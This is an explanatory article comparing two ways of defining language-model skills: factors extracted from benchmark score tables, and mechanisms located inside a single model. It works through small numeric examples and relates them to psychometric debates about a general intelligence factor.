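# Language model skills measured by benchmark factors and by internal mechanisms

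## What does it mean to measure a model's skills from outside and from inside?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its users might describe it as good at arithmetic or poor at following a long argument. Researchers define such skills more exactly in two different ways. Some work from outside, collecting the test scores of many models and looking for a few underlying abilities that would explain how the scores vary. Others work from inside, searching a single model for the parts that carry out a given task. Both groups write of "skills" or "capabilities", but they may not mean the same thing.

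### Models, benchmarks and scale

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes language models as machine-learning systems that predict the next word in a sequence. More precisely, they predict the next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the predictions fit real text better. The largest models have billions of parameters and possibly, Kearns notes, trillions.

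Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates it with a common rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. "Scale" means a model's size or its training compute. It matters because next-word prediction improves smoothly with scale, provided that parameters, text and compute grow in the right proportions. Particular skills can improve less smoothly. Kearns mentions a modular arithmetic task that smaller models seem to fail altogether, with accuracy starting to climb only after about 10²² operations of training.

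Researchers test a skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a typical one, GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find how many she sold altogether. The solution is to divide 48 by 2 to get 24, then add 48 and 24 to get 72. A model's score is the share of test problems on which its final number is right.

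The score also depends on whether the model writes out its working. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters further on the GSM8K training problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give just the answer.

Cobbe and colleagues also made an early forecast. If the solve rate kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. They rightly called this extrapolation naive. Models with thousands of times fewer parameters have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder test, as Kearns reports. Cobbe and colleagues also found one reason why size alone is a poor guide to performance. Training a second model to rank 100 candidate solutions to each problem and keeping the best one improved results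 about as much as making the original model thirty times bigger.

A benchmark score can also misrepresent the skill it is supposed to measure. A model may have seen the test questions during training. The answer key may contain mistakes (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have serious ones). Kearns also cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem sharply changed performance. He therefore borrows a distinction from psychology, where an ability is a "construct" that nobody can observe directly and a test score is only an indicator of it. Indicators of one construct should agree with each other, and should agree less with indicators of other constructs. Checking this requires scores from many models on many benchmarks.

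### A table of scores

Measuring skills from outside starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues filled in such a table for 77 publicly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. One column is GSM8K, and the others cover general knowledge, common sense, programming, truthfulness and the ability to handle several languages.

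A model that does well on GSM8K usually also does well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Kearns cites two earlier studies that measured this pattern with the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tests across 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models. In Ruan and colleagues' table, the first principal component, a single weighted sum of the columns, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. A second component, which emphasizes mathematics and programming, accounts for part of the rest.

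These figures suggest that a GSM8K score mostly reflects a general factor and, to a lesser extent, skill specific to mathematics. It is still unclear what the general factor is. The tables include both small and large models, and large models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scale must explain some of the agreement between benchmarks. Kearns thinks it explains most of that agreement.

### The parts of a model

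Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's components in detail, but a rough picture is enough to begin with.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for every text, so a question about Natalia's clips and a question about a dairy farm run through the same weights and produce different activations.

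Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that goes from the first layer to the last. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Components can affect one another across layers and positions only through the stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's final state into probabilities for the next token. Because that state is a sum, one can measure how much each component contributed to it.

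A layer has two kinds of components. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head weights the current position and all earlier ones, gathers information from those with more weight, and writes it into the stream at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this retrieval of relevant information as a head's fundamental function.

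The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), comes after the heads and processes each position separately. Its units are neurons, and one can think of each neuron as a pattern detector. The more strongly its pattern is present in the stream, the more of its fixed output vector it adds. Ferrando and colleagues point out that most neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection, so researchers often look instead for a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations that tracks one property of the text.

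Suppose a model has just written "48 / 2 =" in its answer about Natalia and has to produce 24. The two numbers are at earlier positions, so attention heads must bring them forward, since the feed-forward blocks cannot. The architecture doesn't determine whether the division then happens in a few neurons, in some of the heads, or in many of both, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Which parts matter for GSM8K

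Researchers have three main tools for measuring a model's skills from inside. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the text from the model's activations. Ablation means disabling or replacing part of the model to see which tasks the model then does worse on. Attribution means estimating how much each component contributes to an output, usually from gradients, which are the rates at which the output would change with small changes inside the model.

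The three methods give different kinds of evidence. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry some information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. Ablation gives more direct evidence of use, because researchers change the model and observe the effect. However, other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, and a crude replacement can put the model into a state that no normal text would produce.

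In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran an ablation of this sort using GSM8K and five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward blocks by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that pass through it, once on mathematics problems and once on other text. They then picked out the weights that ranked near the top for mathematics but not for the other text, and set them to zero. The models could no longer do GSM8K, but their scores on a reading test and a general-knowledge test fell only about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of weights at random. Multiplying the selected weights by a factor slightly above one instead raised GSM8K performance by 4 to 17%.

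When Christ and colleagues removed the top-ranking weights for mathematics without first sparing those that also mattered for other text, scores on reading and general knowledge collapsed along with those on GSM8K. Models seem to use many of the same weights for word problems and for other tasks, which is unsurprising because solving a word problem requires reading it. The headline result also involves some selection, since the experimenters tried eight cut-offs for the top-ranking weights, from 0.01% to 15% of all weights, and reported the one that worked best. The result is good evidence that each model contains a set of weights with this effect, but weaker evidence that the set has a natural boundary.

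### Two senses of "skill"

So there are two accounts of what lies behind a GSM8K score. In one it is mostly a general ability that varies from model to model, and in the other a set of weights inside a particular model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, observes that the field has no agreed definition of a capability, and treats these as separate ways of supplying one. (It also offers a third, on which a capability is a function that the model reliably reproduces over a stated range of inputs.)

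The outside approach comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with mental tests. It treats a skill as a capability factor, a dimension computed from the benchmark scores of many models that summarises how those scores vary together. The inside approach is inspired by neuroscience and deals with located skills, which researchers identify by the parts of a single model that causally support them. These parts may be weights, neurons, attention heads, directions or a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task.

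The two senses of skill can differ because a capability factor, by definition, describes differences between models. If every model in the table could do a task equally well, no factor would reflect that skill, although each model would still need some machinery for the task. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and lie near the highest level that any model has reached. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Such benchmarks add almost nothing to a factor that describes differences among the best models.

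A test can also miss a skill that a model has on the inside view. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* explains that, on this view, a model can do addition if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even one that is seldom active. A test that never activates the circuit would miss the skill. According to the survey, factors may not correspond to anything that should be called a capability, and labelling them as capabilities could mislead people. It adds that circuit analysis still faces technical obstacles.

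Benchmark factors and internal mechanisms may not identify the same skills. If GSM8K and a programming benchmark load on one factor, the same heads and neurons need not matter for both, since two scores can rise together merely because bigger models are better at both tasks. The survey lists as an open problem how to give a precise meaning to the claim that a model "is using the same capability" on two tasks.

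The other question is which description better forecasts performance on tasks and models that nobody has measured yet. Ruan and colleagues forecast from outside with what they call an observational scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its capability factors. A forecast from inside would start from a model's activations or components. The answer matters to developers and regulators, who need to know what a system can do in general but can test it only in particular situations.

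A benchmark factor can predict a model's scores well without matching a mechanism inside the model. A child's age predicts reading scores rather well but is not a reading skill, and a capability factor that mostly tracks scale might predict GSM8K scores in the same way. A skill that researchers have located inside one model could also be real there and still be of little help in forecasting the scores of another model whose internals no one has examined.

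## How are capability factors extracted from benchmark scores?

The two usual methods are principal component analysis and factor analysis. Both replace the many benchmark columns in a score table with a few new columns. They differ in how they treat anything that affects a model's score on only one benchmark, such as confusing instructions or mistakes in the answer key.

### Principal components of a small table

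Suppose that eight models take four tests and get these percentages (the example is invented):

| Model | Word problems | Algebra | Reading | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 55 | 65 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 75 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 45 | 55 | 75 |
| D | 45 | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| E | 55 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| F | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| G | 45 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| H | 25 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

An analyst usually begins by standardising each column, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Every column here has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, so model A's 75 on word problems becomes 25/15, or 1.67. The analyst then correlates the columns. Word problems and algebra correlate at 0.56, as do reading and general knowledge. Each mathematical test correlates at only 0.33 with reading and with general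 knowledge.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models, subject to the squared weights adding up to one. (The weights are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the sum is the matching eigenvalue.) In this table, each test gets a weight of ½, and the sum has a variance of 2.22. The four standardised columns each have a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.22 out of 4, or 56% of the variation. Since all its weights are positive, it amounts to an average score, with models A to D tied at the top and F last.

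The second component must be uncorrelated with the first and capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Its weights are ½ for the two mathematical tests and −½ for the other two. The opposite signs mean that the component compares the two pairs of tests. Model H, which is much worse at mathematics than at reading, lies at one extreme. The second component accounts for 22% of the variance, and the last two account for 11% each. Keeping only the first two components halves the number of columns and preserves 78% of the variance.

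### How factor analysis treats error

Each score in the table is built from a base of 50, plus or minus 10 points for general ability, 5 points for a leaning towards or away from mathematics, and 10 points for error on that test alone. The variance of each column is 100 + 25 + 100 = 225, of which the tests share 125, or 56%. The other 44% is error. The two principal components kept 78% of the variance, more than the 56% the tests share, because averaging over four tests reduces the error without removing it, and error still makes up half of the second component's variance.

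Factor analysis includes the error in its model of the scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's standardised scores, f is the model's position on each factor, L holds the loadings, and e is a separate error for each benchmark. Kearns points out that principal component analysis is the same equation with e set to zero. The errors are independent of one another, so they can't make two benchmarks correlate. Factor analysis therefore uses the factors to explain the correlations between benchmarks, but not all of each benchmark's variance.

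Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, use a version called principal axis factoring. A correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal, since every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The method replaces each of these with an estimate of the share of variance that the benchmark has in common with the others, known as its communality. A common first guess is the share that the other benchmarks can predict, which is 34% for each test in the small table. The analyst extracts two factors from the altered matrix, works out how much of each test they explain (45%), puts that figure on the diagonal and starts again. The estimate goes to 50%, then 53%, and settles at 56%, which is the share in the recipe. The general factor then explains 44% of the total variance and the leaning towards mathematics 11%. (Four tests are really too few for two factors, and other loadings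 would fit these correlations equally well. Real studies have more benchmarks for each factor.)

Factor analysis can't correct for an individual model's luck. E and F have the same ability and the same leaning in the recipe, but E had good luck on all four tests and F had bad luck, so E averages 50 and F averages 30. No one could tell from their scores that this difference is luck. The method does correctly estimate how much of the variation between models is luck.

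The difference matters more when one benchmark is unlike the rest. Suppose we add a fifth test that has no correlation with the other four. Principal component analysis counts its variance as much as any other test's, so the new test would form the second component by itself, and the contrast between mathematics and reading would become the third. Factor analysis would give the new test loadings of zero and assign all its variance to the error term. When Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on real scores, a single task dominated several of the principal components.

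They also compared factor analysis and principal component analysis with human judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, the average of the factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average of the principal components. This comparison somewhat disadvantages principal components, since the later ones are contrasts in which a high score is no better than a low one. A plain average of the task scores did better than either method, at about 0.86. The case for factor analysis rests more on how it handles error than on this result.

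### Three equations that connect scores, capabilities and compute

Ruan and colleagues chose principal components because they wanted to forecast scores, and their forecasting method consists of three equations. The first describes a model's score B on benchmark i:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

S is the model's capability vector, a short list of numbers, and γᵢ is the list of weights that link those numbers to benchmark i. Under this equation, a few numbers are enough to approximately reconstruct all the benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues test this by checking how much variance the leading components capture. Their table contains only base models (models without further training to follow instructions). The first three components capture about 97% of the variance, so the researchers use three numbers for each model.

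They call the first component "general capability" because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call the second "reasoning capability" because it emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third "programming capability" because it mainly reflects programming. The last two names can mislead. Components are uncorrelated by construction, and because the first has positive weights on every benchmark, the second must have some negative ones. A high score on "reasoning capability" therefore means that a model does better at mathematics and programming than its general level would suggest, so even a weak model can score high on it.

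The second equation links the capability vector to training compute C:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The subscript f stands for the model's family. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute shifts the capability vector by the same amount, but the shift (θ_f) and the starting point (ν_f) differ between families. Ruan and colleagues report that a straight line explains over 90% of the variation in the first component within each family.

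In their data, Llama-2 7B took about 70 times as much compute to train as Phi-1.5, a small model from a different family trained using synthetic text, yet both score 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Compute is therefore a poor scale for comparing these two models. A single capability number wouldn't describe them well either, because Phi-1.5 does better on a programming test (34% to 13%) and Llama-2 7B does better on a multilingual test (75% to 51%).

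The third equation covers a new task, one that played no part in computing the capabilities:

E ≈ σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

E is the score on the new task as a fraction between 0 and 1. (Ruan and colleagues write the equations for error rates, but the form is the same for accuracies.) The weights β measure how much each capability matters for the task, and α reflects how hard the task is. σ is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. As the quantity inside the brackets rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, so steady growth in capability can look like a sudden jump in performance. Ruan and colleagues also let the curve's ceiling fall as low as 0.8 when fitting it, though the best value was usually 1.

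Substituting the second equation into the third gives a sigmoid in log compute for each family, which is the older kind of scaling law for benchmark scores. Inverting this relation gives the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model on the task. Ruan and colleagues use this Llama-2 equivalent as the horizontal axis of their graphs. Because the capability vector comes from scores alone, the method also works for models such as GPT-4 whose training compute is secret. Components that summarise existing scores well do not necessarily produce accurate forecasts.

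### One factor, three or eight

Other studies have reported different numbers of factors. The earliest, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one, while Maimon and colleagues settled on eight. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes one large component and a doubtful second one.

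| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac, as reported by Kearns | 591 | Tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard | Factor analysis | A general factor with 66%, and one narrower factor |
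| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning tasks | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | First component about half, second borderline |

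The percentages in the last column are not strictly comparable. Those for principal components are shares of the total variance, including error, while Kearns's 72% is a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common.

Most of these studies are exploratory and let the data determine every loading. Ilić and Gignac instead tested a theory with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which benchmarks may load on which factor. They took their factors from a standard theory of human intelligence, which has separate abilities for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. According to Kearns, this division did not fit the scores of language models. A factor model with one general factor did fit, once they added a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

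In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component has positive weights on every benchmark. Among the twelve benchmarks with the most weight, the weights are fairly even, ranging from 0.30 on a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The second component has positive weights on tests of operating a computer and carrying out long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Its analyst thinks this component reflects Anthropic's training priorities. If so, a factor can represent either a skill or a developer's choices.

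### The choice of benchmarks and models

A factor can appear only if the table includes benchmarks that reveal it. One of Burnell and colleagues' three factors is "language modeling". The four tasks that load most heavily on it are language tests, and three of them directly measure how well a model predicts the next token. Ruan and colleagues had no such tests in their table, so they could not have found this factor. Burnell and colleagues say that the result of any factor analysis depends on the tasks, and that other abilities, such as creative writing, might appear if someone tested them.

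Haznitrama and colleagues extracted their single factor from ten benchmarks that they chose because the field widely accepts them as measures of intelligence or practical ability. All ten have loadings above 0.76, which isn't surprising given how they were chosen. The researchers also gave no more than ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle about finding the missing piece of a pattern. Those results had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of standard benchmarks. With so few models, this figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that the one-factor result holds for a particular kind of benchmark.

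The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation between benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In Ruan and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA scores fall from 48% to 33% as the Pythia models grow from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while HellaSwag scores rise from 27% to 70%. In the Qwen1.5 family, both scores rise with size. Truthfulness and common sense would therefore look like opposites in a table of only Pythia models, but like parts of a general ability in a table of only Qwen1.5 models.

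When a sample contains few models, one or two unusual ones can create a factor. In the reasoning scores published by Burnell and colleagues, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.58 and 3.11. The next highest score is 1.04, and most of the 29 models are below zero. These two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor largely reflects how they differed from the other models available at the time. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that their factor model fitted the data rather poorly. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found much the same three factors, but reanalyzing the same 29 models can't show whether the factors would appear in others.

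Large tables taken from public leaderboards also contain many slight variations on the same model. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Kearns kept nearly all of his, so his sample of 4,395 models contains fewer than 4,395 independent cases.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

A table with many benchmarks yields many components, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. Kaiser's rule, an old one, keeps components with a variance above 1, the variance of a single standardised benchmark. In the invented table, the second component has a variance of 0.89, so Kaiser's rule would discard it, even though the recipe contains a separate leaning towards mathematics. Maimon and colleagues combined this rule with a requirement that the factors capture 85% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which selects the number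 of factors that best balances fit and simplicity.

Haznitrama and colleagues, Epoch AI and Kearns all used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method generates tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real table and keeps only the real components that are larger than the random ones. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor. In Epoch AI's data, the second component was about as large as chance would produce. Chance correlations shrink as the number of models grows, so in a table of thousands of models, even slight factors are kept. Kearns kept five factors, but in his later analyses two of them explained hardly any of the shared variance.

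Maimon and colleagues checked their choice of eight factors by trying other numbers. Some factors merged or disappeared with six or seven, while using nine or ten left the original eight roughly unchanged and added little. Leaving out 30% of the models, or any one task, also made little difference. This is fairly good evidence that eight is a reasonable number for their data. However, some of the eight factors are weak. The highest loading on "Social / Ethical Judgment" is 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance even on that task.

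### Rotation

The correlations do not completely determine the loadings. In the small table, each mathematical test loads 0.67 on the general factor and 0.33 on the second, while each of the others loads 0.67 and −0.33. If we plot the tests as points on a graph with the two factors as axes, we can rotate the axes by 45 degrees without moving the points. The mathematical tests now load 0.71 on one factor and 0.24 on the other, and the reverse is true for the remaining tests. Both sets of loadings reproduce the correlations exactly (0.71² + 0.24² and 0.67² + 0.33² both come to 0.56). Before the rotation, a dominant general factor accounts for 44% of the variance and a minor one for 11%. Afterwards, a mathematical factor and a language factor account for 28% each.

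Analysts usually rotate factors so that each benchmark loads heavily on only a few of them, which makes the factors easier to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin rotation allows them to correlate. Burnell and colleagues used oblimin and report that varimax gave similar results. Ruan and colleagues and Epoch AI used principal components without rotating them.

Much of the apparent disagreement between one factor and three may come from this. Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", and their largest factor explains only 33% of the variance. But the average correlation among their 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first unrotated component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 of the variance, or 58%. Their three factors are also positively correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51. One large general factor and some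 smaller contrasts would describe the same correlations equally well.

### Transformed and missing scores

Before any of these steps, the analyst has to decide whether to use raw percentages. Kearns argues that benchmark scores rise along an S-shaped curve, but factor analysis assumes linear relationships. He therefore also ran his analysis on scores transformed to undo the curve. The transformation enlarges differences near the top and bottom of the scale. With raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the next for 16%. With transformed scores from the same models and tasks, the dominant factor split in two, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

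Most methods need a complete table, so missing scores also have to be filled in. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores and filled the gaps with values predicted by the principal components. That tends to make the data look simpler than they are, but with so few gaps it can hardly have mattered. Epoch AI's table probably had many more gaps, because its capability index draws on 39 benchmarks and a model needed only eight scores to qualify for the analysis. It filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose other scores were most similar.

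Filling gaps with scores from similar models tends to strengthen whatever pattern makes the models similar. In the small table, suppose nobody had tested model A on general knowledge, where its true score is 45. The most similar model on the other three tests is C, which scored 75 on general knowledge. Giving A the same 75 doubles the correlation between word problems and general knowledge, from 0.33 to 0.67. With more models and five neighbours, each gap would have a much smaller effect.

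### Naming the factors

The last step is to name the factors, and no statistical test can show whether the names are right. In Burnell and colleagues' study, a cognitive scientist labelled each task with the main ability it required, and the factor names came from these labels. Maimon and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, propose names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings on each factor.

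Studies differ in which benchmarks they group with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, it loads 0.96 on a "reasoning" factor that also includes TruthfulQA and a test of social bias. Ruan and colleagues' "reasoning capability" groups mathematics with programming. In Maimon and colleagues' results, GSM8K is split between two factors, neither named for reasoning. It loads 0.46 on "Specialized Domain-Knowledge QA", where the strongest tasks include medical exam questions, and 0.39 on "Faithful Summarization & Quantitative Precision". Two studies that both report a reasoning factor may therefore have measured different things, so readers need to compare the loadings.

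## Must a factor found across models be a mechanism inside each one?

A factor found across models need not be a mechanism inside each one, because it describes how the models differ from one another. Benchmarks that share no mechanism can produce a large factor, and a mechanism can be needed for every benchmark without producing a factor at all. Simple arithmetic shows both. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in human intelligence for more than a century.

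### A factor without a shared mechanism

Suppose that eight benchmarks use eight mechanisms with no parts in common, and that models trained with more compute have better versions of all eight. In suitable units, each score is

scoreᵢ = compute + noiseᵢ

where compute has a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent for each benchmark. The variance of each score is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Any two scores have only compute in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The first principal component of eight such benchmarks has a variance of 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6, which is 82.5% of the total standardised variance of 8. The other seven components get 2.5% each.

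The first component here almost entirely reflects compute, since a model's average score correlates with its compute at 0.98, though an analyst might take the component for strong evidence of a general ability. (In the real scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, the first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance.) Among models of equal compute, only the noise varies, so the correlations fall to zero and the component vanishes. Among models with half the original spread of compute, the correlations are 0.5 and the first component accounts for 56% of the variance. The size of the general factor therefore depends on which models the analyst includes, even though nothing inside any model changes.

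### A shared mechanism without a factor

Every benchmark requires a model to work out what the question is asking for. Suppose that each model has a set of attention heads that does this, and that they do it equally well in every model. Disabling those heads would ruin all eight scores. But the heads add the same amount to every model's score on a given benchmark, and standardising the scores removes that amount, so the heads have no effect on the correlations between benchmarks.

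If the analyst added some older models that often misread the question, a factor would appear, even though the original models would work as before.

### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that a single general factor underlies all mental tests. If one factor is responsible for all the correlations between tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. A test with a loading of 0.9 should then correlate 1.5 times as strongly with any third test as a test with a loading of 0.6 does. Spearman later treated this constant ratio as proof of a general factor.

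Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. Each die stood for one elementary factor, and a test score was the sum of certain dice. Two tests correlate when they share dice, and the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the geometric mean of the number of dice in each test. One of his tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so they correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

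Thomson simulated ten tests with 145 dice. Each of 109 dice counted towards only one test, and each of the other 36 counted towards two to five, so no die counted towards more than half of the tests. Yet the correlations between the tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those between ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate the scores of 36 boys, and the results met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. He would have needed scores from more than a thousand boys to tell the two arrangements apart.

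Thomson warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller factors. He had chosen the overlaps deliberately, which somewhat weakens the demonstration. However, he pointed out that many other arrangements would have worked.

His later theory did not need a careful arrangement. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, dates its mature form to 1950 and 1951. In that version, each test samples from a pool of "bonds", or small mental elements. If one test uses a random fraction p of a large pool and another uses a random fraction q, they share a fraction pq of the pool. The dice formula gives a correlation of pq/√(pq), which equals √p × √q. A single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would give the same correlation. For instance, tests that use 81% and 64% of the bonds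 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the bonds were neurons in a language model, a benchmark's loading would measure how much of the network the benchmark uses.

### Separate processes that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), offered an explanation in which the tests need not share any parts. In their mutualism model, separate mental processes such as memory and language help one another develop. Each process grows and eventually settles at

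xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is process i's own resource, such as the size of the brain system it depends on, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly process j helps it.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew every resource independently. With all the M values set to zero, the final levels were uncorrelated, but with them set to 0.05, the correlations were near 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. This follows from the equation, because at 0.05 the level of each process is proportional to its own resource plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 resources. Every process shares that sum, so any two correlate at 0.51. A simulation with no mutual help, but with resources that correlated at 0.5, gave much the same pattern.

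The sum of the resources predicts a person's general score, but it is not a single underlying ability. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that one person may score well because of an exceptional resource for memory, and another because of one for language. Two language models could also have the same score on a general factor because of different strengths.

### Causes of differences and causes within an individual

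Even a real cause of the differences between people may not be part of how any one person thinks. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that an unobserved variable such as general intelligence may cause differences in test scores between people. They deny that this justifies a causal claim about an individual, which would require a model of the processes within that individual. Training compute in the eight-benchmark example is a cause of this kind. It explains why one model outscores another, but it is not part of the process by which a finished model answers a question.

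Weinberger (2015) objected that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it acts within each subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models with such variables. The dispute matters less for principal components, such as those that Ruan and colleagues and Epoch AI computed. Borsboom (2006) notes that a component is a weighted sum of the scores, so it cannot cause them, just as an exam total cannot cause the marks on individual questions.

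Molenaar and Campbell make a related argument in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*. They use the ergodic theorems, which give the conditions under which averages over many individuals match averages over time for one individual. Roughly, everyone must follow the same process, and its statistics must not change over time. Molenaar and Campbell think these conditions nearly always fail in psychology, and when they fail, analyses of differences between people don't apply to the individual.

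The relation within an individual can even have the opposite sign from the relation across individuals. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic subspace analysis*, describe two aspects of performance that draw on one limited resource. People with more of the resource do better on both, but each person has to divide a limited supply, so doing better on one means doing worse on the other. In the paper's typing example, a skilled typist is faster and more accurate than a beginner but makes more mistakes when hurrying.

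Molenaar's argument applies to language models only by analogy, because a finished model has fixed weights and doesn't develop over time. Researchers can instead study how the model's activations vary from text to text, or how its scores change when they disable part of the model. Neither kind of variation has to follow the pattern of differences between models.

### How much of the factor is scale?

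In the eight-benchmark example, the general factor reflects only scale. Kearns examined how far this is true of the dominant factor he found across 4,395 models, a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. A logistic curve based on the logarithm of the parameter count explained slightly less than half of the factor's variation (R² = 0.474). Size predicted even the most predictable single task only a little better (R² = 0.52). Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for scale.

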